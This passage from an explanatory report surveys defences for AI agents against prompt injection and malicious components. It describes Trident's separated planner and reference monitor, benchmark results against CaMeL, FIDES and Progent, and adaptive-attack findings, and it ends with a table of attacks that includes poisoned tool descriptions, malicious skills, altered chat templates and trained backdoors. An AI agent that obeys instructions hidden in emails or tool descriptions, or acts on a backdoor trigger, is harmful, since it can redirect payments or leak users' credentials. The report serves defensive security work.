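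Isolation protects the rest of the computer. A sandbox without passwords or access keys gives malicious code much less to steal, and a list of approved addresses can stop the code from sending data elsewhere. But the approved list may include a service that the attacker can also use. The Nx malware, for example, uploaded stolen credentials to GitHub, which most developers need to access.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

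Some designs go further and keep the model that chooses an agent's actions from reading untrusted text. *Trident* (2026) describes one that uses three models and an ordinary program called a reference monitor. In the paper's example, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice, and the user asks the agent to deal with it. A hidden line in the email gives the attacker's bank account as the caterer's new one.

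1. A policy model reads the user's request and the administrator's fixed rules, and writes the permissions for this task. It allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier already on file. It never reads the email.
2. A data model reads the email but can't use any tools.
3. The planning model chooses the actions without reading the email. It may ask the data model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as which of three known suppliers sent the invoice.
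4. Other details, such as the amount, stay sealed. The planner can pass them to a tool but can't read them.
5. The reference monitor checks each tool call against the permissions. Payments may go only to an account in the company's supplier records, so it blocks a payment to the account in the email.

The monitor also counts the bits of information the planner receives from untrusted text. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice between three suppliers as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The administrator sets a limit β for answers and a limit σ for feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded. If the trusted inputs, user decisions and random choices are fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions, which is 8 when the limits add up to 3 bits.

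In practice, this bound is too loose to give much protection by itself. On the paper's new benchmark, ReplanInject, typical runs used at least 24 bits in total, enough for over 16 million sequences. The researchers set limits that were too high to take effect in any run, so the security results come from the sealed text, the permissions and user approval.

ReplanInject has 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to decide what to do based on untrusted content. These are the results with GPT-4.1 when the user approves every request:

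| Design | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% |

If the user had instead rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident would have succeeded. Trident asked for approval about once per run.

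CaMeL completes few of these tasks because it writes its whole plan before reading the content. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data as trusted or untrusted and uses the labels to decide which actions are safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that labelling becomes restrictive because the software has to assume that a model's output depends on every source the model combined, so one untrusted email can make everything after it untrusted.

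Trident also has substantial drawbacks. With no attack under way, a GPT-4.1 agent using Trident completed 60.7 per cent of the ReplanInject tasks, compared with about 86 per cent for an undefended agent. Each attacked run cost about 10 cents instead of one. On AgentDojo, an undefended agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, so Trident reduced the share of completed tasks from 86.6 to 79.4 per cent with no measurable gain in security. The researchers avoided the newest models because those resist such attacks.

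These designs offer much less protection against malicious components than against hostile text passed on by honest ones, such as an email connector. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Trident gives tool definitions to both its planner and its policy model. A poisoned description would therefore reach the models that choose the actions and write the permissions. Only the administrator's fixed rules and the user's approval could still block the attack.

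There is also little evidence on attackers who adapt to a particular design. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that most published results come from fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences, which relied on filters or the model's own training, also did well on such sets, but when other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 of these defences, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

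Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defence, did no better. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Trident's developers also tried adaptive attacks, the best of which succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time when the user approved everything.

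### How well current models resist

Training has made models considerably more resistant to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different versions of the test, so the figures don't reliably show which model is safer.

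Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent.

Tests that use a fixed collection of attacks can also understate the risk. VentureBeat reports that in a separate coding test of Opus 4.8, an automated attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts. That is higher than the attack success rate against the model over 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test. Extra safeguards around the model reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 2.09 per cent.

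Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. He still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

None of these figures measures resistance to malicious components specifically. OpenAI's card describes the attacks as instructions in "untrusted content". TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists emails, web pages, files, repositories and tool responses as places where such text can arrive. A tool response may come from an installed component, but the list does not include tool descriptions, skills or chat templates. A model might resist an order in an email yet follow the same order in a skill, because users normally want it to follow a skill's instructions. The closest evidence for tool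 descriptions is Shaikh and Montaruli's test, in which results varied widely between models.

### What registries and standards bodies require

Most of the published guidance is voluntary. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025, which includes supply-chain vulnerabilities. Its separate list for MCP includes tool poisoning and tampering with software components. Companies can use these lists to plan their defences, but OWASP can't enforce them.

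The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to have policies for risks from third-party software and data, but doesn't prescribe specific checks for skills or MCP servers.

Registries can set conditions for publication, but these mainly concern identity. When the official MCP registry opened in preview in September 2025, publishers had to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. The registry left security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to other catalogues. The identity check makes impersonation harder, but an attacker can pass it with a new account or domain.

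Skill registries vary widely in how they scan skills. According to Yang, Ying and colleagues, ClawHub uses its own rules, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard, while skills.sh uses scanners from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. SkillsMP, which lists over four million skill files, and skills.rest run no scanner. A scan doesn't always lead to removal, since ClawHub has let users download a skill that its own review rated suspicious.

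### Defences against each type of attack

In this table, "prevents" means the defence blocks the attack if it works as intended, and "limits" means it makes the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. The column on separate planning covers designs like Trident, which nobody has tested against most of these attacks.

| Attack | Provenance and pinning | Scanning | Permission limits and isolation | Separate planning | Model robustness |
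|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Limits: a fingerprint reveals later changes, but not text that was malicious from the start | Limits: it finds familiar wording, but attackers can rephrase | Limits: the agent can misuse only the access it has | Limits: the planner trusts the description, but fixed rules still apply | Limits: some models rarely obey, while others often do |
| Malicious skill | Misses: the attacker can be the genuine publisher | Limits: the best scanners find most, with many false alarms | Limits: a sandbox without credentials leaves less to steal | Misses: an agent must trust a skill's instructions to use it, and its scripts run separately | Limits: the model may refuse, but some code runs before it can |
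| Replaced plugin | Prevents: the agent rejects code that doesn't match the pin | Misses: the scan covered the version before the replacement | Limits: the new code can reach only what the sandbox allows | Misses: the plugin's code can act without the planner | Misses: the code needs no decision from the model |
| Altered template | Limits: comparison with the original reveals changes, but many are legitimate | Limits: special tools find crude cases, while ordinary file scans miss them | Limits: it can block harmful actions, but not false answers | Limits: hidden text reaches the planner, but fixed rules check its actions | Misses: the text appears to come from the operator |
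| Trained backdoor | Limits: it can reveal a swapped model, but not poisoned training data | Limits: it finds some backdoors, mostly in small models | Limits: it restricts what the model can do once triggered | Limits: a trigger in untrusted text reaches a model without tools, but other triggers may reach the planner | Misses: StruQ and SecAlign failed against a secret marker |
| Stolen token | Misses: the thief doesn't need to change any component | Misses: the thief's requests contain no component to scan | Limits: a narrow, short-lived token gives less access for less time | Misses: the thief bypasses the agent | Misses: the thief doesn't need to use the victim's model |
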